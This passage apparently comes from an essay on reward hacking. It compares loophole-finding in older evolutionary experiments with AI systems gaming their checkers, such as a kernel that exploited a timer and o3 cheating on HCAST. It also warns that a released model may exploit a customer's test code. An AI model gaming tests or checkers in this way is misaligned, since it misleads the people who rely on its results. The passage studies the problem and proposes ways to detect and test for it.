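Individual exploits are fragile in both the old cases and the new ones. Thompson's circuit lost some of its accuracy on another part of the chip, and Sakana's kernel failed when a user changed the order of two programs. AlphaEvolve's bunched points give no advantage when the checker uses exact arithmetic. The old cases predict the new ones well in this respect, and the practical advice carries over. One way to test for an exploit is to change a condition that should not matter to a legitimate solution and see whether the score falls.

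The old cases also suggest that repairing one flaw may expose another. After the physicists enforced one physical law, Punch's carbon atoms broke a second. Krcah's search produced somersaults once towers no longer worked, and CUDA-L1's developers had to deal with stored results and altered settings as well as the timer. Each exploit was easy to block, but the search continued and could find others.

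Krcah's experiment produced a creature that could fall over in one particular way, and he could switch off the separate evolutionary program that had found the loophole. A released language model, by contrast, contains both the habits it learned in training and much of the ability to look for new loopholes. A developer can therefore repair every flaw in the training tasks and still release a model that reads a customer's test code and finds a flaw there.

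One could answer that this is a pessimistic view of what a model learns in training. A model trained on well-made tests may learn that honest work is rewarded, and o3's low rate of cheating on HCAST shows that even a model that often cheats can attempt most tasks without cheating. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on tasks with known loopholes and one on repaired versions, and then giving both new tasks whose loopholes neither has seen.
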